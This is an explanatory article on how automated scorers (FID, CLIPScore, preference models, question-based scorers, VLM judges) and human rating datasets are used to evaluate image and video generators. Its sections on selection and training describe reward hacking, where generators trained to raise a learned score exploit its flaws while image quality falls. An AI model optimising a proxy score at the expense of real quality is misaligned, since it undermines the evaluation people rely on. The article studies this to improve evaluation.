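# Human preference benchmarks for image and video scoring metrics, and the limits of ranking generative models by learned scores

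## Automated scorers for generated images and videos

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are models that turn written prompts into images and videos. They produce far more output than people have time to look at, so developers leave most of the judging to automated scorers. A scorer takes an image or video, usually with its prompt, and returns a number that stands in for a person's opinion. Developers use these numbers to rank generators, choose which of several outputs to keep, and train new generators.

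A learned scorer can disagree with human annotators even on a simple prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares two images generated from the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors". Annotators marked one as clean and found artifacts, such as distorted or physically impossible shapes, in the other. HPS (Human Preference Score), a scorer trained on people's choices between images, gave the clean image 0.2795 and the flawed one 0.2988. The annotators labelled flaws rather than choosing a favourite, so the disagreement is strictly about which image is sound. Two other scorers gave the images identical scores. An object detector, which checks whether the requested things are present, gave both 1.0, and a vision-language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt gave both 0.0.

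Part of the reason for such a spread is that the scorers compute quite different things.

### Distance from real images

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, makes no use of a prompt. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to compare a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones. They ran the real images through Inception-v3, an image-classification network, and recorded the values in its last pooling layer, which amount to 2,048 numbers per image. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. Each set then has a mean vector $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$ (with the subscript $w$ for the real world), and FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

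$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. The first term grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one. The second grows when the spread differs, so a generator that produces the same good face repeatedly scores worse. As a check, Heusel and colleagues distorted photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the distortion increased.

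FID measures a set of images, so it cannot be used to choose between two individual images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism and adds that distance from real photographs leaves out what people prefer. A more recent problem is that generators can now score better than real photographs on FID, where lower scores are meant to indicate more realistic images. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for this work, real images held back from the training set have an FID of 1.68, while *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) brings a generator's FID down to 0.72. People shown pairs of images still chose real ones over those from the best generator in the study, whose FID was 0.77. Yang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to FID's reliance on a single, dated network. When they averaged the distance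 over six networks, on a scale where real held-back images score exactly 1, the same generator scored 1.89.

### Similarity between text and image

CLIPScore brings the prompt in. It rests on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million captioned images on the web to place a picture and its caption close together. One network turns the image into a vector $v$, the other turns the text into a vector $c$, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it as

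$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only changes the scale. Cosines in practice ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the multiplication spreads them over most of the range from 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues built the metric to judge captions written for a given image, but researchers working on generators used it for the reverse task, judging images made for a given text.

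CLIPScore carries over imperfectly to generated images. CLIP's text network comes close to treating a sentence as a bag of words, so it tends to conflate "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", an example from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. Scores also vary with the style of the picture. A CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, according to Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, so a score means little unless the reader knows what kind of image it describes.

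### Preference models

FID and CLIPScore use no human judgments of generated images, whereas preference models such as ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series are trained on them. Their developers show people several outputs for one prompt, record which ones they prefer, and train a network to predict the choices.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $r(x, c)$ be the score that the network gives image $x$ for prompt $c$. The model sets the chance that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ at

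$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the network scores the preferred image 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted chance of the choice people made is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training also adjusts the scores more strongly for pairs the network ranks wrongly, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference is about 0.73 in size for the reversed pair and 0.27 for the correct one. Xu and colleagues applied this loss to rankings of four to nine images, and a ranking of nine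 without ties gives 36 pairs.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged, and training does not fix an absolute level. Yet *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers use these models to score single images, even though the models are trained on pairs. This mismatch is harmless when the images being compared were generated from the same set of prompts, because any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels. But it is risky to treat an image that scores 0.8 on one prompt as better than an image that scores 0.6 on another.

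Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, flaws and faithfulness to the text all at once, so a network trained on such pairs can predict many votes from style alone. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by holding the image fixed and varying the prompt, so that style could not help the models choose. Popular preference models were poor at identifying which of two descriptions fitted the image. Preference training had made HPSv3 worse at this than the capable vision-language model it was built from.

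### Questions about the image

Another way to check faithfulness is to turn the prompt into a quiz. In TIFA, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, a language model picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, with their correct answers. A second model discards questions it would answer differently. A visual question-answering model then looks at the image and answers what remains, and the score is the share of questions it gets right:

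$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{\text{number of answers that match the prompt}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", TIFA's quiz includes "Is this a dog?", "Is the dog wet or dry?" and "What is the dog doing?". There are two questions on each of six elements, making twelve before any filtering. If all twelve were kept, an image that was correct except for a dry dog would score 10/12, or 0.83, and the answers would show where it lost points. The cosine similarity behind CLIPScore doesn't show which elements are wrong. Hu and colleagues show a prompt for which TIFA and CLIPScore rank images from two versions of Stable Diffusion in opposite orders.

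Scorers that quiz a model about an image can get contradictory answers. The model may say that there is no motorcycle in the picture, then answer yes when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. Cho and colleagues designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph, named for the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on sentence meaning, to prevent this. It splits "a blue motorcycle" into two indivisible statements: there is a motorcycle, and the motorcycle is blue. Each statement becomes a yes/no question, and if the answer to one is no, the procedure skips any questions that depend on it. Asking about one fact at a time also removes the ambiguity in a question like "is there a blue motorcycle?", where "no" could mean that the motorcycle is another color or that there isn't one.

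Splitting works less well when the meaning lies in how the parts fit together. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found the Davidsonian method asking "is the someone happy?", which is close to useless with two people in the frame. Their own scorer, VQAScore, drops the decomposition and asks one question about the entire prompt. The number is the probability that a question-answering model gives to the word "Yes":

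$$\text{VQAScore} = P\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{text\}’? Please answer yes or no.”}\big)$$

Because VQAScore uses the probability of a "yes" rather than the answer itself, two images that both earn a "yes" can differ in score, with one at 0.95 and the other at 0.6. However, the score doesn't itemise what went wrong. Lin and colleagues also extended VQAScore to video by averaging it over sampled frames. An average does not depend on order, so the same frames in reverse would get the same score, which is a serious gap for any prompt about movement.

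### VLM judges and current practice

A VLM judge is a general vision-language model (VLM), which accepts both images and text, instructed to grade or compare outputs. Early versions such as VIEScore consisted of carefully written instructions for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. Judges now overlap with question-answering scorers, because the model that answers the scorer's questions is often a general VLM too. A judge can also be built for a very narrow task. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images and an automatic search for the best instruction wording to build one that checks only for artifacts. Its score is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains any artifacts. It gave the clean bird image 0.8355 and the flawed one 0.4844.

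Most of the scorers named so far date from 2024 or earlier. Papers from 2026 still use them, largely for comparison, and FID remains the customary metric on ImageNet. Newer work uses larger base models and many more votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry preference model on top of Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM with 27 billion parameters. They used about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast on the public comparison site Arena between April 2025 and June 2026. They randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images so that the model would rely less on such surface properties.

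They did not trust the preference model on its own, so they also used a checklist for each prompt. A Gemini model wrote the questions in advance, about 18 per prompt on average, and a Qwen VLM answered them for every image. A second checklist covered unwanted additions. For some faults, the VLM compared an image with one from the untrained generator, in both orders because such judges can favour whichever image comes first.

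Other recent designs change the preference score itself. *HPSv3++* (2026), the latest HPS version, accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its training has progressed, whereas earlier versions scored all images the same way. *AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the single opaque number with a weighted list of written criteria. UnifiedReward and RewardDance use VLMs that output their judgment as text or as the probability of an answer.

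### Measuring, selecting and training

Xu and colleagues used ImageReward in all three of the ways scorers are now used: to rank six generators by average score, to pick the best of 64 images for a prompt, and to train a generator to score higher. These uses place different demands on a scorer, so one that ranks generators well may not be suited to the other two.

A scorer can make many errors on single images and still rank generators correctly. The ranking used the average score of 1,000 images from each generator. If the scorer's errors on single images are independent, averaging shrinks the typical error by a factor of about 32. An error that affects all generators equally doesn't change the ranking. Errors that consistently favour or penalise one generator do distort it, for example when the scorer overrates saturated colour and only one of the six generators produces it.

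Selecting gives up the protection of the average. The generator produces $n$ candidates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i}\, r(x_i, c)$$

The candidates come from the same generator and the same prompt, so they are often close in quality, and small scoring errors can change their order. Worse, when the scorer overrates an image, that image is more likely to rank first.

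Training goes further than selection because it changes the candidates themselves. The developer adjusts the generator's weights to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original version. Selection can only exploit a flaw in the scorer if the generator already produces images that trigger it. Training can make such images common, and can also lead the generator to produce images unlike any that people rated when the scorer was built.

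Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on FID, which improved one small generator's score from 3.31 to 0.81. They then trained the same starting model on the distance measured with SigLIP 2, a more modern network. Its FID rose to 7.71, worse than the starting model's, but its objects had better structure than the FID-trained model's.

Even when a scorer is used only for measurement, the field slowly optimises for it if researchers publish whatever improves a benchmark figure and drop the rest. Yang and colleagues describe nearly a decade of work on FID this way. The general warning is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s about monetary policy. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a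 good measure." *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a set of prompts with human ratings, cites the law when discussing VQAScore's difficulty with fine visual detail and ambiguous wording.

Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on their combination of a preference score and checklists, and the trained model beat the starting version in blind votes. When they trained it on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

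## How people's ratings of generated images are collected

Preference models learn from records of human judgments, and researchers check other scorers against similar records. The judgments are mainly Likert ratings, in which a person grades one image on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5, and pairwise choices, in which a person picks the better of two images generated from the same prompt. For both, dataset builders have to decide which prompts and generators to use, what to ask, how many people should judge each image, and how to deal with careless answers. These decisions can change the results by more than the gap between competing generators.

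### GenAI-Bench, step by step

*GenAI-Bench* is a good dataset to examine because its documentation accounts for every rating. Lin and colleagues released a first version with VQAScore in April 2024, and the full version followed in June.

The prompts came from graphic designers who use tools such as Midjourney in their work. The designers helped list the skills that generators still lacked, then wrote 1,600 prompts to test them. They could borrow ideas from an older benchmark and brainstorm variations with ChatGPT, but had to avoid celebrities, copyrighted characters and anything a viewer could not verify by looking. The last rule was a response to T2I-CompBench, an earlier benchmark whose prompts were mostly machine-written. One of them describes a butterfly's wings as "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal", which no rater can mark as present or absent. The prompts can also be repetitive,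 and 40% of the 1,000 about texture use the word "metallic".

Every prompt in GenAI-Bench has a tag for each skill it tests, with more than 5,000 tags in all. The basic skills are objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The advanced skills are counting, comparison, negation, universality (words such as "every" and "all") and differentiation (telling apart two things of the same kind, such as a cat asleep on a table and another playing under it). About half of the prompts test at least one advanced skill.

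The team ran six image generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SD-XL, SD-XL Turbo, DeepFloyd-IF, Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3) on all 1,600 prompts. They ran four video generators (ModelScope, Floor33, Pika v1 and Gen2) on 800 of the prompts. Three of the video services had no API, so the team downloaded the clips from their websites by hand. All ten generators date from 2024 or earlier.

Three hired annotators then answered one question about each output: "How well does the image (or video) match the description?" A grade of 1 meant "does not match at all", 2 "significant discrepancies", 3 "several minor discrepancies", 4 "a few minor discrepancies", and 5 "matches exactly". Grades 3 and 4 differ only in "several" versus "a few", and people may well draw that line in different places. The question asks only about the match to the prompt, so an ugly picture with the right contents should get a 5.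 The developers list aesthetics, toxicity, bias and video motion among the qualities their ratings leave out.

Images received 28,800 ratings (1,600 prompts × 6 generators × 3 raters) and videos received 9,600 (800 × 4 × 3), for a total of 38,400. The first version had 15,810 ratings, from 527 prompts, ten generators and three raters. Including a companion dataset, GenAI-Rank, the project gathered more than 80,000 ratings in about 800 hours of work at $12 an hour, or roughly 35 seconds per rating and less than $10,000 in wages.

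Because the grades have fixed labels, the averages are fairly easy to interpret. DALL-E 3 averaged 4.3 on basic prompts, between "a few minor discrepancies" and an exact match, but 3.4 on advanced prompts. On prompts with a negation, it averaged 3.0, no better than Midjourney v6. Gen2, the strongest video generator on basic prompts, averaged 3.6 on them and 2.9 on advanced prompts.

A second dataset is also called GenAI-Bench. It comes from GenAI-Arena, a site where the public votes between outputs, and contains those votes rather than grades. A scorer's reported accuracy on GenAI-Bench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset the paper used.

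### What an alpha of 0.72 means

The usual check on ratings is whether different people give the same image similar grades. *GenAI-Bench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos. This statistic, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised, compares two amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same image, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. For numerical grades, the disagreement between two ratings is commonly the square of their difference. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. Alpha is about 0 if the raters agree no more than they would if the grades were shuffled among the images, and negative if they agree less than that.

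Suppose three raters give four images the grades 5, 5, 4; 4, 4, 3; 3, 3, 2; and 2, 2, 1. For each image, two of the three pairs of raters differ by one point, so the average squared difference within an image, $D_o$, is 0.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the twelve grades is 3.21, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/3.21, or 0.79.

If all four images are instead good and each one gets 5, 5, 4, the raters disagree as much as before. But the grades now have hardly any spread, so $D_e$ falls to 0.48 and alpha drops to −0.38. Alpha therefore depends on the images as well as on the raters. A high alpha is easier to reach on a dataset like GenAI-Bench, which mixes weak generators with strong ones and easy prompts with hard ones. The same three annotators, equally careful, would probably get a lower alpha on images from ten excellent generators.

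In GenAI-Bench, disagreement among raters was 28% of the chance level for images and 30% for videos, which corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 and 0.70. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones, so these ratings support only tentative conclusions. A high alpha also doesn't show that the ratings are correct, since three raters who all miss a sixth finger in an image would still agree perfectly.

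### Large sets of pairwise choices

Training a preference model usually takes far more judgments than GenAI-Bench contains, and developers have mostly collected them as choices between images. Four datasets supplied the judgments for most of the preference models described so far. Xu and colleagues collected one for ImageReward. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) provided the choices used to train PickScore. The HPS series uses several Human Preference Datasets, including HPDv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), and HPDv3, from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

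| Dataset | Choices | Source of prompts | Who chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | 8,878 prompts by Stable Diffusion users | Annotators from a professional labelling company | Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 in the training set for PickScore | 37,523 prompts by 4,375 users of a web app | The same users | Other people guessed 68.0% of users' choices |
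| HPDv2 | 798,090 | Stable Diffusion users' prompts after a rewrite by ChatGPT, and photo captions | 57 contractors | Two annotators agreed on 78.1% of pairs |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | HPDv2 prompts, machine-written photo captions, Midjourney users' prompts | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | Average "convergence" of 76.5% |

Prompts from real users often include the names of artists and art sites. Wu and colleagues found the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, and the name of the art site ArtStation in 28.5%. Style words like these help a generator only if it saw them in training. They can also contradict each other, as when one prompt asks for both a renaissance oil painting and hyper-realism. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove the style words, which made the prompts easier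 to judge but less like what people type. They also criticised Pick-a-Pic for repetition: 34.9% of its examples come from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that recur more than 50 times.

Unlike the other sets, Pick-a-Pic has people judge images generated from their own prompts. A user of the web app types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Kirstain and colleagues recruited people through social media, required a Google or Discord login, and banned anyone who judged implausibly fast. Other raters don't know what a user had in mind when writing a prompt. When friends and colleagues of the developers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing, which exceeds 50% because the scoring gives credit for predicting ties. Someone else's rating of an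 image is thus a limited guide to whether the person who asked for it is happy with it.

Hired annotators follow instructions that partly determine what "preferred" means, especially when the better-looking image matches the prompt less well. Wu and colleagues told annotators to put a clearly better-looking image first even if the other one fitted the prompt better. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture of a cat with elf ears beats a blurry, malformed one that comes closer to the request. Prompt match mattered mainly when two images looked about equally good. Xu and colleagues gave similar instructions, ranking fidelity and harmlessness above prompt match for most tasks, but they let a clearly better match win if the image was only slightly worse in other ways. A model trained on either dataset will therefore tend to favour looks, and some of what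 it learns is the developers' policy rather than the annotators' own taste.

Quality control can push the data further towards the developers' judgments. Xu and colleagues tested applicants and turned away those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. For the ImageReward test set, they then took 466 prompts from the annotators who agreed more with the researchers. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means the test partly measures how well a scorer matches the researchers. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, and applicants had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

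### Counting choices and comparing agreement

The reported dataset sizes overstate how many separate judgments people made. Most of HPDv2 comes from 107,515 groups of four images. A single annotator ranked each group from best to worst, and each ranking implies six pairwise choices, for a total of 645,090. One misplaced image can therefore make several of the six choices wrong. The test portion is more reliable because ten annotators ranked each of its 400 groups of nine or ten images. These rankings account for the remaining 153,000 choices.

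ImageReward's annotators ranked images by dragging them into five slots, each holding at most two images. The largest sets had nine images, so at least four pairs had to tie, leaving at most 32 of the 36 pairs usable.

The agreement figures need care as well. Two people who choose at random between two images agree half the time, so a percentage of agreement can look better than it is. If chance is set to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, as with alpha, ImageReward's 65.3% becomes about 0.31 and HPDv2's 78.1% about 0.56. Another way to read the numbers starts from the share $p$ of people who prefer one of the images. The chance that two people agree is

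$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 65.3% is what one would see if every pair of images split people about 78 to 22.

HPDv2's annotators may have agreed more often than ImageReward's because their image pairs were easier to compare, rather than because they were better annotators. Wu and colleagues broke agreement down by generator. Their annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.0. The second figure is almost the same as ImageReward's 65.3%, and ImageReward's images all came from Stable Diffusion. People agree much less when two images are close in quality, and developers rely on these close comparisons to tell whether a new generator beats the last one.

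HPDv3 was meant to improve on this by collecting more opinions per pair. Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5% for HPDv3, against 59.9% for HPDv2. Wu and colleagues, however, reported a much higher figure for HPDv2, 78.1% between two annotators. The two papers evidently measured different things, so it is safest to compare the HPDv3 figure only with Ma and colleagues' 59.9%.

To train HPSv3, Ma and colleagues then kept only the annotated pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. The Midjourney choices, each made by a single user, bypassed this filter. Dropping contested pairs removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which careful people prefer different things. As a result, people appear to agree more in the scorer's training data than they actually do.

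A choice between two images also does not show whether either is good. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that an image can win because it is excellent or because the other is poor. They add that the images used for comparison soon go out of date, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

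### How the question and the raters change the result

For that reason Otani and colleagues preferred grades, and they tested how reliable grades are. They surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from the main computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automatic scores. Of the 20 that used human ratings, 18 reported how many images they had tested, but only four reported how many ratings each image received, and none reported any measure of agreement between raters. Many tested fewer than 100 images per generator, whereas Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 to get a stable ranking in their own experiment with captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

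One study tested how the wording of its questions affected agreement between raters, measured by alpha. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, graded 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion. With ordinary labels for the five grades, alpha was 0.07 for how well the image matched the caption and 0.18 for its quality. With more precise descriptions of each grade, alpha rose to 0.26 and 0.39. Some of the gain for quality may have come from a change in the question, which now asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real instead of asking about quality in general. For caption match, only the precision of the wording changed.

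Choosing different workers had an even larger effect. The loosest filter admitted adults with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, which sounds strict. These workers spent a median of 12 seconds on each task, and alpha for realism was 0.11. Workers with Amazon's "Master" status took 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The grades themselves moved too:

| Workers | Average realism, Stable Diffusion | Average realism, real photographs | Gap |
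|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest filter | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
| Masters | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

Ratings of the same generated images fell by more than a point on a five-point scale, and the gap between their ratings and those of real photographs doubled. A paper that reported only the average rating, as most in the survey did, would give readers no way to notice the change. Otani and colleagues therefore released their ratings for each image, along with a template for reporting how a study was run.

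*GenAI-Bench* followed the protocol of Otani and colleagues but reported a much higher alpha, 0.72. Theirs was only 0.19 for prompt match on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. GenAI-Bench's prompts are not easy either, so difficulty alone may not explain the gap. One possible reason is that Otani and colleagues spread the work over 40 online workers, while GenAI-Bench used three annotators, who each rated thousands of outputs and so could develop consistent habits. If so, part of the 0.72 reflects conventions that the three annotators came to share, which a fourth might not have followed.

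A broader test of these choices came from Google. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, varied both the prompts and the form of the question while keeping the same four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen. They used two sets of about 1,000 prompts. One, Gecko(R), came from existing datasets after resampling for better coverage. For the other, Gecko(S), they used a language model to write most of the prompts around 12 skills and 36 sub-skills, such as drawing gibberish words or giving each of several objects its own colour. Raters judged the images in four ways:

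- they graded from 1 to 5 how consistent the image was with the prompt, with an option for "unsure";
- they marked each word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure;
- they answered the small yes/no questions of the Davidsonian Scene Graph, the job that a model does in the automated version;
- they compared two images side by side.

The ranking of the four models depended on both the prompts and the form of the question. By average rating, SDXL came first on Gecko(R) and Muse came first on Gecko(S). On Gecko(R), Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, just behind SDXL, when raters graded from 1 to 5, but last when they answered yes/no questions. Wiles and colleagues could detect this difference because they used more than one form. Most benchmarks use only one, so their results can't show whether another form would change the ranking.

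Some of these reversals were noise. Wiles and colleagues then counted one generator as better than another only if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired ratings, gave a probability below 0.001 for a difference at least that large arising by chance. Under that rule, SDXL lost the lead it had in the raw averages on Gecko(R) and tied with Muse, which they judged the best of the four generators overall.

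The more detailed questions also produced more agreement. Marking words gave alphas between 0.66 and 0.82, while grading from 1 to 5 gave alphas between 0.36 and 0.78. Part of the advantage comes from averaging over many words, which smooths out individual slips. Marking every word took only about 30 seconds longer per image than choosing a grade. Side-by-side comparison did worse than the detailed forms, with alpha below 0.5 in six of twelve match-ups. This runs against the common view, shared by Otani and colleagues, that comparisons tend to be more consistent than grades. Both can be true, because comparing may be easier than grading, but alpha for a comparison falls whenever the two generators are about equally good.

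Results from the different rating forms differed even more for single images than for generators. Wiles and colleagues used each of the three one-image forms to predict which image people had preferred side by side, and each was right about 70% of the time. Even a scorer that predicted 1-to-5 grades perfectly would therefore get many side-by-side choices wrong, so no scorer can fully match both.

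### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest reason is inattention. The workers who spent 12 seconds per task and barely agreed with one another were probably not looking closely, and better screening helped. Asking more people also helps, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

Other disagreements come from the prompt. Wiles and colleagues found that raters split over prompts such as "a futuristic sculpture", which people can picture in many ways, and one that mentions a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that a rater may never have seen. When the researchers kept only the prompts with less disagreement, 531 from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S), the results from different ways of asking raters conflicted less often. On Gecko(S), every way of asking produced the same ranking of generators. But the filtered test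 is narrower and possibly easier, and it can't show which generator best handles prompts like "a futuristic sculpture", which people do use.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the images are about equally good. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images from two generators. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.57 and 0.58 on two collections of photo captions but only 0.33 on a third set of prompts. On some of the prompts where all three annotators disagreed, both generators had done well, so the split vote accurately reflected the images.

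Collecting more votes does not remove differences of taste. Suppose that 60% of people choose image A over image B. If A really is better and each person has a 60% chance of noticing, the majority of three people is right about 65% of the time and the majority of 101 people about 98%, so a larger panel solves the problem. If instead A has more vivid colours, which 60% of people like and 40% don't, a larger panel measures the split more exactly, but the label "A is better" remains wrong for 40% of people. A Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these cases, because in both it learns a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and ranks A above B.

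Even people who know the rating rules well disagree. ImageReward's developers agreed with one another on 71.2% of image pairs, not much more often than their annotators did. Wu and colleagues write in the HPDv2 documentation that it is usually hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from noise or from different aesthetic standards.

Wu and colleagues report that 57 contractors annotated HPDv2. Of these, 32 were women and 25 were men, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old, and none had specialist training in art. But the researchers did not record which person made each choice, so nobody can use HPDv2 to check whether older and younger annotators, or men and women, preferred different images. Nor can anyone use it to check whether a group this small and young resembles the people who use image generators.

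Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for every user, so its data can help separate differences in taste from random errors. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a personalised reward for each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices, holding back 50 choices per user as a test. If a user's earlier choices predict the later ones better than the crowd's choices do, the difference reflects taste, since random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to the next.

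## Agreement tests: how well scorers predict ratings of images

An agreement test runs a scorer on images that people have already judged and measures how closely its output matches their judgments. Developers usually report such a result, often as a single percentage, when they introduce a new scorer. Published percentages for the same scorer can differ by more than ten points because they depend on how the test counts ties, what the raters judged and how the researchers chose the images.

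### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose that people rate four images, A to D, at 5, 4, 4 and 2, and a scorer gives them 0.90, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.10. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how close the ratings and scores come to lying on a straight line. With $h_i$ for the rating of image $i$, $s_i$ for its score and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

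A Pearson coefficient of 1 means that the scores and ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The four images give 0.99. Because the formula uses the size of the gaps between scores, the coefficient can fall even when the scorer ranks every image correctly. With scores of 0.90, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, the order of the images stays the same, but the coefficient drops to 0.68.

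Kendall's coefficient uses only the order. Four images make six pairs. A pair is concordant if the image with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs, the simplest version is

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N_c + N_d}$$

Five of the six pairs are concordant. The sixth, B and C, has equal ratings, so it drops out and $\tau$ is 1. Another version, tau-b, keeps such pairs in the denominator and gives 0.91. Kendall coefficients are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers state which version they use.

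Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer gets right. Deutsch and colleagues, who work on machine translation, argued in *Ties Matter* (2023) for treating each pair as a choice among three outcomes: the first wins, the second wins, or they tie. If $N_t$ is the number of pairs that tie in both the ratings and the scores, then for $n$ images

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_c + N_t}{n(n-1)/2}$$

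The scorer in the example gets 5 of the 6 pairs right, or 83%. Its one error is scoring C slightly above B, although people rated them the same.

### Why ties matter

A scorer that outputs decimals almost never gives two images the same score, while human ratings from 1 to 5 often tie. If 30% of the pairs in a dataset tie, and ranking one image in a tied pair above the other counts as an error, a scorer that never outputs a tie cannot exceed 70% agreement, even if it orders every other pair correctly.

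Tie calibration deals with this by treating two scores as equal when they differ by less than some threshold. The researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. In the example, a threshold of 0.06 turns B and C, which are 0.05 apart, into a tie. The next smallest gap is 0.15, so the other five pairs don't change and the scorer gets all six right. Each scorer gets its own threshold, which matters because their scales differ so much. The two HPS scores for the bird images, for example, were only 0.02 apart. Because the threshold is chosen using the same ratings that grade the scorer, the result slightly overstates the scorer's accuracy.

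Leaving ties out causes the opposite problem, since a judge can then look accurate by calling most pairs a tie. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested scorers and VLM judges on pairs in which one image was verifiably better, and reported accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with tied pairs excluded. On pairs that contrast a safe image with an unsafe one, GPT-4o scored 35.3% by the first method and 100% by the second, because it called nearly two thirds of the pairs a tie and judged the rest correctly.

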